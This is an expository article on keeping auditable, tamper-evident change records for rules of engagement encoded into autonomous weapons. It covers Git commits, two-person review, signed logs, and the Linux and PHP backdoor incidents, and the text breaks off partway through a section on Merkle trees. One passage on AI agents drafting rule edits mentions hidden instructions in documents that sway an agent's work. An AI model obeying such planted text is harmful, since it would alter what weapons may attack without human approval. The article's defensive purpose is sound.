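# Audit trails and readable change records for encoded rules of engagement

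## Engagement rules as files, and how they can be changed unnoticed

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders from a competent authority that set when, where, against whom and how armed forces may use force. Governments and commanders write them for a single operation or as standing orders, combining legal, political and military limits. They may be stricter than the law of armed conflict, but they may never permit an attack that the law forbids. *Rules of Engagement*, a textbook chapter by an author at the United States Military Academy, traces them to the conflict between the United States and North Korea in the 1950s.

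For most of the time since then, a rule of engagement has been a text that people read. An autonomous weapon, which the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 defines as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, cannot read an order. Someone has to rewrite the order as encoded rules, which are settings or logical conditions that the weapon applies. These rules refer to other files, such as a map of protected buildings or the model that recognises vehicles. A weapon's configuration is the complete set of files that determines what it may engage (encoded rules, maps, lists, software and models).

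One edit to a configuration file can change what thousands of machines may attack without anyone receiving a new order. Such a change is a silent edit if someone entitled to know about it does not find out. Audit trails and readable change records are the main technical way to address this problem. They preserve who changed what, when and on whose authority, in a form that a lawyer or commander can check.

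### How armed forces change a rule on paper

Countries differ on the legal status of rules of engagement (ROE). The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), which officers from four countries wrote for any nation's use, notes that some armed forces treat ROE as guidance and others as lawful commands. Drafters using the handbook choose rules from numbered series (31 covers the identification of targets, 57 covers zones) and adjust them to the mission, much as they would software settings. The handbook also provides separate message formats for requesting, authorising and implementing a rule.

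Much of the American procedure is public. It is based on the Standing Rules of Engagement, a 2005 instruction from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which the Department of Defense (2023) released with the classified passages removed. The Secretary of Defense approves the standing rules, and commanders adapt them to a mission through numbered additions called supplemental measures. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter of the US Army's Operational Law Handbook, describes which measures each authority may add. Generally, only the President, the Secretary or a combatant commander (the officer in charge of US forces in a whole region or function) may approve measures that permit something otherwise restricted. Lower commanders may add only restrictive measures. A commander who tightens a rule that the Secretary approved must still notify the Secretary.

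A commander who finds the rules unclear or too tight for the mission can ask for new ones. A lawyer and the operations staff draft the request and justify it. The request then goes up the chain of command until it reaches someone with the power to grant it, and any headquarters on the way may turn it down. An approved rule comes back down level by level, and each commander adds restrictions within his or her own power before sending it on. For example, if a combatant commander's rules don't restrict unobserved indirect fire (artillery or mortar fire at a place that nobody on the firing side can see), a task force commander who wants to restrict it adds the appropriate measure to the message sent to the field.

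Every message carries a serial number. Each unit numbers its requests and its approvals separately, and an approval cites the request it answers. For example, Approval Serial Five may answer one unit's Request Serial One, and Approval Serial Six may answer another unit's Request Serial Three. The first sample message in the 2005 instruction goes to one task force, with copies to twenty other offices and headquarters, and the sender asks for an acknowledgement. It concerns a fictional border conflict between two countries, Purple and Yellow, and requires US forces to stay at least 50 nautical miles from both coasts. A later sample lifts that limit. Its closing paragraph explains in ordinary sentences that the forces no longer have to stay 50 miles out but should keep warning American merchant ships away.

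The instruction also contains a printed form for recording its own amendments, with columns for the change number, the date of the change, the date someone entered it and that person's name. Staffs have to catalogue all requests and approvals and make sure that only the latest serial is in use anywhere in the force.

Changes to the rules can still be missed. The rules may change often in the first days of an operation, and *Rules of Engagement* advises military lawyers to review the message traffic for anything they missed and to stay in touch with lawyers at higher headquarters who know what is coming. Soldiers carry a summary of the rules on a pocket card. The chapter suggests printing each new version on a different colour of card and destroying the old ones, or putting an "as of" date on every card.

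### What is lost when nobody reads the order

The same Army chapter states that ROE work only when "understood, remembered, and readily applied under stress", and it calls for soldiers to practise them in staged encounters, such as a checkpoint where role players grow more threatening. As a useful side effect, a soldier who has to remember and act on a rule notices when it changes, and can ask what it means or point out that it makes no sense for the street he is patrolling. Investigators can also ask him months later what he had been told.

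A drone that loads a new rules file applies any changed number immediately and, unless its designers arranged otherwise, keeps no record of the old one. It also won't object to the change. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, ask whether a robot should refuse an order that is manifestly unlawful or that breaches the rules of engagement, and they treat the ability to do so as something a future machine may have. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argues that people can limit a machine that cannot revise an agreed set of actions on its own. That is a real advantage, but it holds only while the machine's set of actions remains the one people agreed to.

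Turning rules of engagement into files removes less human scrutiny than it might seem, because people at the bottom of the chain usually checked only a summary. The textbook chapter *Rules of Engagement* observes that junior officers seldom see the full rules, and Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy writes in the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that soldiers often get a memory card with a simplified version. Most of the scrutiny happens higher up, among the staff officers who draft the rules, the lawyers who brief on them and the headquarters that acknowledges receipt. All of these people are still there when the rules become a file, but a software update can reach the weapon without any of them reviewing it.

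Encoding rules in files also has advantages. Every machine in a fleet can store and retain exactly the same rule, and a computer can compare two versions character by character. This can make up for the lack of human readers only if someone keeps the versions and looks at the comparison.

### Attempts to encode the rules

Devitt points out that armed forces have used software to keep weapons within lawful operation for more than forty years. Attempts to write a commander's rules in a form that a machine can follow and a person can understand are newer. A naval research programme, a philosophical proposal and a prototype from computer security show how far these attempts have come. All three are research rather than fielded weapons.

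The naval programme is at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), a study that the arms maker Raytheon funded, describes a Mission Execution Ontology. This is a formal vocabulary that defines kinds of thing, such as missions, goals, vehicles and constraints, and the relations that may hold between them, so that software can check a set of orders for contradictions. The researchers write orders in this vocabulary, check that they are logically coherent, run them in simulation and repeat the cycle until the orders are ready to use. They tried the method on four naval scenarios: a sailor overboard, a drifting lifeboat, a pirate attack on a merchant ship, and a hospital ship that an adversary has rigged to give off the electronic signature of a warship. In the hospital ship scenario, a robot swarm that reacts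 at once attacks a friendly or neutral vessel, which is a war crime. Requiring a human to confirm the ship's identity before the swarm can attack prevents this.

*Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) describes a mission as a graph of goals. A vehicle can leave a goal when it succeeds, fails beyond recovery, or recognises that continuing would violate a constraint. For each vehicle, the model lists the goals it can carry out and the constraints whose violation it can predict. A program can use this information to prove that no path through the mission leads a vehicle to violate a constraint.

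The proof does not cover the conditions that signal a looming violation, because they are not in the model. Developers have to describe them separately, in text and diagrams, and the researchers assume that the robot can read its surroundings well enough to recognise them. A rule about keeping away from hospitals could therefore appear in the ontology as a constraint that the vehicle can identify, while the distance itself sits in another file. Someone could halve that distance and the proof would still hold. The programme's ideas grew partly out of sea trials with two autonomous underwater vehicles, Phoenix and Aries, but the 2020 work relied on simulation and recommended developing a process for qualifying unmanned systems for the Navy.

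Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, starts from medicine. An advance care directive records which treatments a patient wants or refuses, for a time when the patient can no longer decide. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive" for machines that will act too fast, too slowly or too far away for anyone to supervise. A commander would work through scenarios in simulation with lawyers and technical experts, slowing fast systems down and speeding slow ones up until a person can follow them, and would then sign a directive that authorises the machine's behaviour for the coming period. Devitt lists nine kinds of content:

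- a description of the machine
- the conditions it may operate in
- the authorised missions and their parameters
- the governing legal obligations
- the commander's goals and tolerance for risk
- the lines of responsibility
- safety procedures
- arrangements for recovering damaged machines
- the records needed for later review

Those records cover what the machine does and encounters, but not amendments to the directive after the commander has signed it. Devitt does expect planners to use the lessons of one operation in the directive for the next. Devitt notes that in medical law, a patient's directive loses validity if it rests on misleading or partial information, and argues that a commander who signs without the relevant facts likewise cannot bear full moral responsibility for what follows. The omission matters because, by the same reasoning, a commander who signed one set of parameters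 has not consented to another. Devitt acknowledges that advance care directives have a poor record of changing what happens to patients. The proposal is a concept with no software, and it leaves the specific legal and operational requirements to each state.

*REGARD* (Panigrahi, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes working software for defending computers, which acts as a checkpoint between a program that plans responses to a cyberattack and the program that carries them out. The planner submits each proposed action with its source and target. REGARD checks the proposal against a set of rules and allows it, denies it, or allows it and logs it. It blocks any action that matches no rule, which is cautious but requires the people who write the rules to anticipate every legitimate action. Where rules conflict, the stricter one applies. In one example, one rule forbids deleting anything in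 a folder of user files and another permits deleting the administrator's subfolder, so REGARD blocks the subfolder's deletion.

In that example, the permission has no effect while the prohibition stands. If somebody later removes the prohibition, the permission takes effect even though nobody has edited it, and a reviewer who looks only at the deleted line will not see it.

Of the three projects, REGARD addresses rule changes in the most detail. Its programming interface supports version control, which the developers say helps with audits, and an administrator regularly backs up the rule database to a secure place. But a single role, the "domain expert", both creates and validates the rules, and the author field in the sample rule names an organisation rather than a person. The team demonstrated the prototype on a web system and a network management system, with two rules for each.

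Lawyers have asked whether ordinary rules of engagement could govern military AI. The Asser Institute's *Controlling Military Artificial Intelligence Harnessing Rules of Engagement and Military Directives* (2025) grew out of a workshop on that question in The Hague in November 2024. Vestner, in the Lieber Institute article, thinks they could, largely because commanders can fit them to each mission and adjust them as events unfold. That flexibility also makes it possible to change the rules unnoticed. ROE usually come with a statement of who may change which parameters at each level of command, but that statement does not show who actually made a change.

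### A patrol drone with five settings

For example, a fictional patrol drone runs version 41 of a rule file with five settings, and version 42 changes one of them.

| Setting | Version 41 | Version 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted target classes | A fixed list | Same list |
| Minimum distance from protected sites | 500 m | 300 m |
| Minimum identification confidence | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Human confirmation | Required | Required |
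| Authority lapses after | 6 hours | 6 hours |

Write *d* for the distance from the target to the nearest protected site, *c* for the confidence that the drone's recognition model assigns to the identification, and *t* for the time since a commander gave the authority. Under version 41 the drone may engage only if

target class is on the list AND *d* ≥ 500 m AND *c* ≥ 0.90 AND a human has confirmed AND *t* < 6 h.

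Because "and" joins the conditions, relaxing any one of them enlarges the set of permitted attacks. The edit from 500 to 300 metres changes one character but shrinks the protected circle around a small building from about 0.79 to 0.28 square kilometres, a 64 per cent cut. A vehicle 400 metres from a clinic cannot be attacked under version 41, but can be under version 42 if the other four conditions hold.

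Human confirmation offers less protection here than it seems to. Under version 41, the drone would never have asked an operator to confirm that vehicle as a target. An operator who thinks the 500-metre limit still applies may therefore take the request as a sign that the distance is acceptable.

There may be nothing wrong with version 42. Perhaps the 500-metre distance shielded enemy rocket launchers that were firing on a town, and a commander with the authority to change it, advised by a lawyer, judged that 300 metres was enough for the small warhead in use. The important questions are who approved the change and who knew about it.

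A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. A common method, SHA-256, reduces a file of any size to 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single digit in the file, such as a 5 to a 3, produces a completely different hash. Anyone with a copy of the file can repeat the calculation, so two people can confirm that they hold identical files by comparing hashes over the telephone. The hash does not show what changed or who changed it.

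To sign a file digitally, the signer's computer combines a secret key with the file's hash to produce a signature. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which the signer gives out. The check fails if a single character of the file has changed or if a different key made the signature. Brutzman and colleagues include digital signatures among the technologies for protecting orders to unmanned vessels. A valid signature shows which key was used to sign the file, but not whether the key's owner read the file, had the authority to approve it, or told anyone.

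### Four kinds of silent edit

The simplest case is an unauthorised change, where an intruder, or a technician with access to the maintenance computer, changes 500 to 300. The drone will fly with the new limit if it doesn't check the file's signature. Rejecting any rule file without a valid signature prevents this, as long as the secret key is safe. Keeping outsiders away from the controls solves only part of the problem. REGARD's administrators open its rule-editing pages only to the organisation's internal network, which doesn't stop someone already inside it.

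An authorised change that nobody announces is harder to catch, because every technical check succeeds. The right commander approves version 42, signs it and has it loaded, but the legal adviser who cleared the 500-metre limit hears nothing, and neither does the allied unit running the clinic. In the paper system, changing a rule without telling people takes some effort, because the same message changes the rule and announces it. When the rule is loaded as a file, the weapon receives it through one channel, and people learn of the change through another only if somebody remembers to tell them. Cole and colleagues call it critical that partners in a multinational force share information about their rules with its commander. An unannounced restriction can also do harm, because a patrol that counts on the drone for protection needs to know that the drone will now hold its fire near the market.

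A rule's effect can also change when someone alters the data it depends on. If a clerk deletes the clinic from the list of protected sites, the rule file still contains the 500-metre distance, and its hash and signature are intact. But the drone now measures the distance to the nearest site still on the list, and may attack a vehicle parked at the clinic's gate. A mapping team can produce a similar result by storing each site as a single point instead of an outline. If a hospital compound is 300 metres across, a vehicle 400 metres from its outer wall is 550 metres from its centre, so the rule forbids the attack under the old map and allows it under the new one.

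A new recognition model can shift the 0.90 threshold in the same way. Devitt explains that a model's confidence reflects how well an object fits what the model learned, not the chance that the object is really there; a sensor might report a truck with 95 per cent confidence when it is looking at cardboard cut-outs of wheels. If the old model gave a certain blurred image 0.85 and its replacement gives it 0.93, the drone will now accept an identification that it used to reject. The people who update maps and models may regard this as routine maintenance and not realise that they are changing rules of engagement. The change record therefore has to cover the whole configuration, not only the rule file.

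The last kind happens afterwards, when somebody rewrites the record. Suppose the drone destroys a vehicle 400 metres from the clinic on a day when only version 41 had approval. An officer who backdates the approval of version 42 makes the strike look permitted. Alternatively, a commander who did approve version 42 removes the entry, and the blame falls on the operator or the manufacturer. The weapon's limits stay the same, but investigators, lawyers and victims can no longer learn what they were. The form in the 2005 instruction has separate columns for the date of a change and the date of its entry, so an honest late entry is visibly late, but the form does not stop someone from replacing the page in the binder. An administrator can also overwrite a row in an ordinary database without leaving a visible mark. A signature alone is not enough either, because whoever holds the key can sign a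 new file today and date it last month.

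## Recording and approving each change

Software developers have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because one changed line in a shared file can alter what a program does on millions of computers. Their main tool is version control, which records every past state of the files, along with who changed what and when. The most common system, Git, works with any kind of file, so it could hold the drone's rules, site list and maps as easily as program code.

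### What a commit contains

A folder of files with its history is a repository, and each recorded change is a commit. As Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security*, explain, a commit represents the whole repository at one moment, not just the lines that someone edited. It contains:

- the hash of a list of all the files, known as the tree
- the hash of the previous commit, known as the parent
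- a name, email address and date for the author, who wrote the change, and for the committer, who entered it
- a message describing the change

Git computes a hash over all of this and uses it as the commit's identifier. If *H* is the hash function and *h*₄₁ identifies the commit that holds version 41, then

*h*₄₂ = *H*(tree₄₂, *h*₄₁, names, dates, message).

Because *h*₄₁ is an input to *h*₄₂, and *h*₄₀ is an input to *h*₄₁, altering an old commit changes the identifier of every later one. An officer who copied *h*₄₂ into a notebook can check the entire history up to version 42 against that string.

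Whoever controls the repository can still replace the chain. A branch, such as the main line of work, is only a movable name for the latest commit, so they can build a different chain and point the name at that. *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* examined 111 million public repositories and found rewritten history in 1.22 million of them, or about 1 per cent. Rewriting can have legitimate uses, but some projects had used it to change their licences retroactively.

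The author's name on a commit proves very little. *git.php.net server compromised, move to GitHub, and delayed updates* (PHP.Watch, 2021) points out that Git takes it from settings on the user's own computer, where anyone can enter any name and email address. The dates come from the same computer. A digital signature on the commit is much better evidence, because it requires a secret key. Git can check a signature but has no system for deciding whose keys to trust. The developers of Guix, a tool for installing software, keep a list of authorised keys in the repository. Anyone can then check an archived copy years later without a network connection, as *Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022) explains, which would help an investigator looking into an old strike.

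Git stores the signature inside the commit, so changing the signature changes the commit's hash. Ginesin (2026), in *Git Hash Chain Malleability*, showed that someone without the secret key can turn a signed commit into a second one with the same files, names and dates, and a valid signature, but a different hash. Matching hashes still guarantee matching content, but The Hacker News (2026) notes that a blocklist of commit hashes would miss the copy. If a headquarters withdrew version 42 and told every drone to refuse its commit hash, an attacker could offer the same rules under another hash. Refusing the tree's hash would block both commits, because they contain the same tree.

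### From proposal to release

Suppose a headquarters has approved the shorter distance and an operations officer has to put it into the rule file. The officer copies the repository, starts a separate branch, changes 500 to 300 and commits the result. The main branch, from which the drones get their files, still holds version 41. The officer then proposes adding the new commit to the main branch.

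Reviewers compare the order with a text diff, which lists the lines that differ. Here the diff shows a removed line containing 500 and an added line containing 300. The order determines whether 300 metres is allowed, so the reviewers only have to check that the file implements the order and nothing else.

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an industry standard. At the strictest level of its *Source* requirements, two trusted people, either the editor and a reviewer or two reviewers, must agree to each change before it enters a protected branch. They must approve the final text, so an editor who gets approval for a 300-metre limit and then types 30 needs their approval again. Approval also applies to only one branch, so accepting the 300-metre limit for a training range does not approve it for the front.

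The reviewers then sign their approval. gittuf, a free add-on to Git that Yelgundhalli and colleagues developed, stores an approval as a signed statement with three parts: the name of the branch, its current commit, and the hash of the tree the branch will hold after the change. Including the current commit prevents anyone from reusing an old approval to take the branch back to an earlier state. The statement cannot include the new commit's hash, which doesn't exist yet because it depends on when the commit is created.

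Once the approvals are in place, the server merges the change by moving the main branch to the new commit. An officer labels that commit "v42", and a release program signs the package and sends it to the drones. The label is a risk because, like the branch, it can be moved to another commit. *gittuf a signed log for git refs* (2026) describes how, in March 2025, an attacker used a leaked access token to move almost every version label of the programming tool tj-actions/changed-files to one malicious commit. About 23,000 repositories used the tool, and those that fetched it by label during the attack got the attacker's code. A drone should therefore request its rules by hash rather than by label.

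If one person edits the rules and another approves them, nobody can change them alone, by mistake or on purpose. REGARD, the cyber-defence prototype, lacked this protection. A second signature adds little protection if the approver works for the editor and signs whatever arrives.

### The record for version 42

A diff shows that 500 became 300 but not why, and Git accepts any text as a commit message, even if it is useless to a lawyer. A rule change therefore needs a form with set fields. The fictional record below uses the serial numbers of the American paper system to link the file to the order it implements.

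| Field | Entry for version 42 |
|---|---|
| Change | Minimum distance from protected sites, 500 m to 300 m |
| Replaces | Version 41, identified by its commit hash |
| Applies to | Patrol drones of one task force, northern sector |
| Authorising order | Approval Serial Nine, answering Request Serial Four |
| Issued by | The combatant commander |
| Reason | Rocket launchers are firing on the town from positions 350 to 450 m from the clinic |
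| Legal opinion | Reference number, author, date and hash; lawful with the small warhead only |
| Effective from | 14 March, 06:00 UTC |
| Expires | 17 March, 06:00 UTC, returning to 500 m |
| Editor | Operations officer |
| Approvers | Legal adviser and deputy operations officer |
| Other files | Site list, map and recognition model unchanged, with the hash of each |

The legal opinion depends on the small warhead, but none of the drone's five settings covers warheads. A crew could therefore fit a larger one and remove the basis for the opinion without changing the rule file. A reader can see this dependency in the record but not in the diff alone. The opinion may be more secret than the rules, so the record holds a reference and a hash instead of the text. Anyone with access to the opinion can then confirm that it is the one the approvers relied on.

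The expiry date limits how long the 300-metre distance applies, while the six-hour setting in the rule file limits how long a commander's authority to engage lasts. Writing the expiry date in a form doesn't change how a drone behaves, so either the rule file must contain the date, so that the drone returns to 500 metres by itself, or someone must release version 43 in time. Only the first option works for a drone that has lost radio contact.

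The record should be a file in the same commit as the rule. The tree then includes the record, so the approvers sign the reason and the expiry date along with the number. Their signatures must be stored outside the commit, since nobody can sign a file that already contains the signature. The time of recording should come from the server, not the editor's computer. Under SLSA, the server should produce its evidence of who made a change, and how, at the moment it updates the branch.

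### The Linux backdoor of 2003

In 2003 the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, kept its source code in the version-control system BitKeeper. Some of them disliked BitKeeper, so its maker, BitMover, also kept a copy of the code on a public server in an older system, CVS. On 4 November someone changed the CVS copy directly. The entries for the change listed the author as "davem", the account name of the developer David Miller, who denied making it.

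An automatic comparison exposed it. In *BK2CVS problem*, a discussion on the kernel developers' mailing list, McVoy (2003) described how BitMover exported the code to an internal CVS copy, sent the updated files to the public server and compared checksums (short values computed from files, like hashes) on the two machines every night. When one file did not match, the program sent an email. The three newest entries also looked wrong because they did not end with a reference to the matching change in BitKeeper, such as "Logical change 1.14141", as genuine entries did. BitMover found and corrected the problem in less than 24 hours.

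The intruder had added two lines to a function that programs use to wait for something to happen. The lines looked like an error check that tested whether the user's identity number was 0, which belongs to the all-powerful "root" user. Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013) explains that in the C language, "== 0" tests whether a value is zero, but "= 0" sets it to zero. The intruder had written `current->uid = 0`, so any program that called the function with a certain unusual pair of options became root.

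McVoy posted the lines without noticing the missing equals sign, and another developer, Chad Kitching, pointed out what the code did. The checksum comparison had therefore caught the change before the person who ran it understood it. This matters for weapons because a check that two copies match works just as well when nobody present is qualified to judge the edit.

Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, replied that the change could not have reached an official release, because he accepted code only by email or through BitKeeper. McVoy was less sure, since a developer working from the CVS copy might have sent in a patch that included it. A drone has less protection, because the copy it carries determines what it attacks. An intruder who alters that copy doesn't need to get the change into the main repository, so somebody has to run the comparison against the drones' own files.

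### The PHP commits of 2021

On 28 March 2021 a commit appeared in the repository of PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. The commit carried the name of Rasmus Lerdorf, who founded the project, and the message "Fix typo". It added eleven lines that would have let an attacker run commands on a website by sending a request with a misspelled header, "User-Agentt". It also included the line "Signed-off-by: Rasmus Lerdorf", which is ordinary text and not a digital signature.

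Nikita Popov, one of the main maintainers, spotted the commit, reversed it and removed Lerdorf's access. Seven hours later someone committed the same code again under Popov's name, and a third maintainer, Levi Morrison, reversed that commit. PHP.Watch reported that no released version of PHP contained the backdoor.

Finding out how the commits got in took longer. In April Popov admitted on the PHP developers' mailing list that removing Lerdorf's access had made little sense at the time, because any account with access could have submitted a commit under Lerdorf's name. After the second commit, Popov searched the log of the software that controlled access to the repository. It contained all the neighbouring commits but neither of the malicious ones. The team concluded that someone had broken into the server, and moved the project to GitHub, a commercial hosting service.

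That conclusion was probably wrong. The server also accepted changes through a second route, which Popov hadn't known about. It used passwords instead of keys and bypassed the access-control software and its log. The web server's log showed someone guessing a few usernames and getting in as soon as the name was right, which suggested that the attacker already had the passwords, perhaps from a leaked database. Both Yelgundhalli and colleagues and *gittuf a signed log for git refs* still describe the incident as a break-in at the server.

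A drone unit could easily have the same weakness if it logs every update sent by radio but none made through its maintenance socket. An investigator who finds no entry for a change might then suspect an intruder when a technician had made it with a laptop.

### Hiding and rolling back commits

Signing every commit would have made both forgeries harder, but it would not stop someone who controls the server from hiding a newer version. Suppose version 43 restores the 500-metre limit because families have moved into the streets around the clinic. That person could keep presenting version 42 as the newest. Version 42 has a genuine signature and a correct hash, and Git does not sign the branch name that points to the latest commit, so the drone cannot detect that version 42 is out of date.

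Torres (2015), in a message to Git's developers, warned that an attacker between a developer and GitHub could hide security fixes in this way "even if all users sign all commit objects". Torres-Arias, Ammula and colleagues (2016) described the attacks in full in *On Omitting Commits and Committing Omissions*. USENIX's *Errata Slip 2*, a correction to the paper, lists two US military research bodies, DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, among the paper's funders. As a defence, Torres-Arias and colleagues proposed a signed log of what developers do to the repository, and they built a prototype that worked with existing versions of Git with a modest loss of performance.

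gittuf develops that log further. Whenever someone moves a branch or a label, that person's computer adds a signed entry with the name, the new commit's hash and the hash of the previous log entry. All users keep a copy. If a ground station receives version 42 as the latest but the log ends with version 43, its software can reject the file.

The log also covers the rules about who may approve changes. On GitHub and similar services these rules are settings, and an administrator can turn off the review requirement, make a change and turn the requirement back on. Only the service keeps a record of this. gittuf stores the rules in the repository, and its users can require, for example, two of three owners to sign any amendment. An auditor can then check an old change against the approval rules in force at the time. In trials on two large software projects, gittuf added less than 4 per cent to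 storage and took at most 0.59 seconds on average to check each update.

In the remaining attack, a hostile server withholds both version 43 and its log entry, so that everything the drone sees is consistent but old. Yelgundhalli and colleagues leave this attack out of their analysis, arguing that developers are in constant contact by email and chat and would notice it almost immediately. A drone in the field has no such contact. Besides imposing discipline, the expiry date in the record for version 42 limits how long anyone can keep the old rule in force.

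gittuf is still young. According to OpenSSF's *From Sandbox to Incubating*, the Open Source Security Foundation has promoted it from an experimental project to an "incubating" one, and the software has reached its beta stage. In late October 2026 Debian, a Linux distribution, carried version 0.15.0 in its testing edition but had scheduled it for removal because of faults in other software that it depends on.

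The SLSA source requirements are also recent. SLSA (2025) introduced them in version 1.2 of the standard, released in November 2025. They have four levels:

- Level 1 requires version control.
- Level 2 adds a preserved history and evidence of who made each change.
- Level 3 adds continuous enforcement of the organisation's own rules.
- Level 4 adds review by two people.

An organisation may delete material from the history only to meet legal or privacy requirements, and it must document how it handles such requests. The standard has no field for an authorising order or a legal opinion, but an armed force could record both in the custom properties that the standard allows.

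### Stolen keys, shared accounts and emergencies

All of these measures depend on keys and accounts that people can lose or lend. In June 2018 an attacker took over the GitHub account of Gentoo, another Linux distribution, because an administrator had reused a password that had leaked elsewhere. The attacker removed the legitimate developers and added code meant to delete users' files. The code stayed in place for eight to ten hours. If signing keys are separate from login passwords, a thief can't sign a change with a stolen password alone, and requiring two people to sign means that one stolen key isn't enough to approve it.

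When someone steals a key, its owner has to cancel it without casting doubt on earlier signatures. A signed log helps because the order of entries shows which signatures came before the cancellation. The log also makes backdating harder, because a file signed today appears after yesterday's entries, whatever date it carries.

Shared accounts make it harder to tell who signed a change. An operations centre that works in shifts may have a single login and key card for whoever is on duty. A signature then identifies only the position, and investigators need the duty roster to find the person. Conversely, one person with two accounts can satisfy a two-person rule alone. Keys should belong to individuals, and someone with two roles should have a key for each, as gittuf allows.

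The approval process is hardest to follow in an emergency. If a patrol is under fire and the drone's limit prevents it from helping, a technician may type a new limit straight into the machine. SLSA treats changes made while a control is off as a break in continuity, and the organisation can claim the control's protection again only from a later version. gittuf's stricter recovery procedure cancels the improper change and everything built on it, then adds a new commit that restores the last valid state. Doing this automatically for a weapon could be dangerous, because the old limit might return while the patrol is relying on the drone.

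A better answer is a fast approval route within the system. One officer could tighten a limit alone, but loosening it would require two signatures, and the looser limit would expire within hours. This matches American practice, which lets lower commanders add restrictions but not permissions.

### Changes drafted by AI agents

An AI agent may soon draft many of these edits, for example by turning a written order into new settings. Programmers already work this way. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, cite Google's chief executive, who said in April 2026 that AI generates 75 per cent of the company's new code and engineers approve it. They argue that version control assumes a human author whom colleagues can question later. Once an agent's session ends, colleagues can no longer question the agent, and the commit doesn't show which model wrote the change, what instructions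 and documents it had, or which tools it used.

Kainan and Hershman, of the software company JFrog, propose attaching a signed record to each commit. The record would identify the model, the tools, the documents the agent received and the person accountable, and include hashes of the full session logs. The agent would have no access to the logs or the signing key, and a checkpoint would block any commit whose record is missing or invalid. For a rule change, the logs could show whether the agent had worked from Approval Serial Nine or from an earlier draft. They could also reveal a hidden instruction in a document the agent received that had influenced its work.

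The paper acknowledges that a valid signature doesn't show that the record is true or covers every session. The paper reports no results from the system's use. The record must name an owner but need not name a human reviewer. In the paper's example of a developer working with an agent, the same person is both owner and reviewer.

If an agent drafts version 42 and one officer approves it, the change would not satisfy SLSA's two-person rule, because the standard defines a trusted person as a human. A second trusted person must still review it. SLSA lets an organisation permanently exempt a trusted program from review, which makes sense for routine software updates. For a rule file, the same exemption would let a machine change what another machine may attack without any human approving the edit.

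## Making the history hard to rewrite

Whoever runs the server that holds an ordinary log can rewrite the log. If a drone destroys a vehicle 400 metres from the clinic at 06:30 and the second approval for version 42 arrives at 07:10, an administrator can change 07:10 to 05:50 to make it look as if the approval came before the strike. The people with the most to lose from an accurate record may run the server themselves or command those who do.

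Crosby and Wallach concede in their 2009 paper, *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, that it may be impossible to stop such an insider from altering a log, so they try to guarantee that somebody can detect the change. A log built this way is an append-only log. The methods come from the civilian problems of proving a document's date and catching false certificates for websites.

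### Chaining the entries

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) starts with the laboratory notebook. An inventor who may have to prove the date of an idea writes in a book with numbered, sewn-in pages and leaves none blank, so removing or inserting a page leaves traces. A digital file has no binding to show such changes. One solution is a service that keeps a dated copy of every document, but the service could read the documents, lose them, or agree with a client to enter a false date. If clients send only a hash of each document, the service can't read the contents. If the service then signs the hash with the time and returns it as a receipt, it doesn't need to store the document, but it can still sign a false date.

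To prevent that, Haber and Stornetta put information from the previous receipt into each new one. In its simplest form this is a hash chain:

*C*ᵢ = *H*(*C*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *X*ᵢ)

Here *X*ᵢ is the new entry, *C*ᵢ₋₁ is the fingerprint of everything before it, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. Git links its commits similarly. A backdated entry would have to fit between two receipts that other clients already hold. A sceptic can ask the next client in the sequence for a receipt, then the one after that, and so on. The only remaining way to cheat is to forge a chain of receipts longer than the most suspicious challenger would check.

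An office that holds all the receipts can easily rewrite the history, just as whoever controls a Git repository can replace its history. Copies of the fingerprints held by other people protect against this.

Haber and Stornetta also proposed a scheme without a central service. The document's hash selects *k* other clients at random, and each signs the hash with the current time. If a fraction *ε* of the clients would help a forger, the forger must try about *ε*⁻ᵏ documents before the hash selects only accomplices. If half the clients are corrupt and 40 signatures are required, that is about a trillion documents. The scheme needs a large pool of clients who answer quickly, which armed forces are unlikely to have for secret rules.

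Even an honestly issued time-stamp shows only that a document existed by a certain time. The author could have written it a week earlier. Haber and Stornetta therefore treat a time-stamp as evidence against backdating only. For version 42, that would be enough to expose the administrator who changed 07:10 to 05:50.

The drawback of a chain is that confirming one old entry belongs to it requires a hash for every later entry. Crosby and Wallach calculated that in a log of 80 million events, this takes 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes. A log of approved rule changes would never grow that large, but if a thousand drones each reported their current configuration once a minute, their log would pass 80 million entries in under two months.

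### A tree of eight entries

Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, replaced the chain with a tree of hashes. Ralph Merkle had earlier used such trees, now called Merkle trees, to authenticate a directory of encryption keys. The computer hashes each entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until only one hash, called the root, remains.

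The best-known logs of this kind belong to Certificate Transparency, a system for monitoring the certificates with which websites prove their identity. Companies called certification authorities issue these certificates, and a certificate issued to the wrong person lets that person impersonate a bank or a ministry. The public logs let website owners look for certificates they didn't request. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, sets out the exact rules for the tree and notes that the same mechanism could log any kind of data. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 9162 with the status "Experimental".

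A leaf is the hash of one entry *d*, and a parent is the hash of the two hashes below it:

leaf = *H*(0x00 ‖ *d*)

parent = *H*(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

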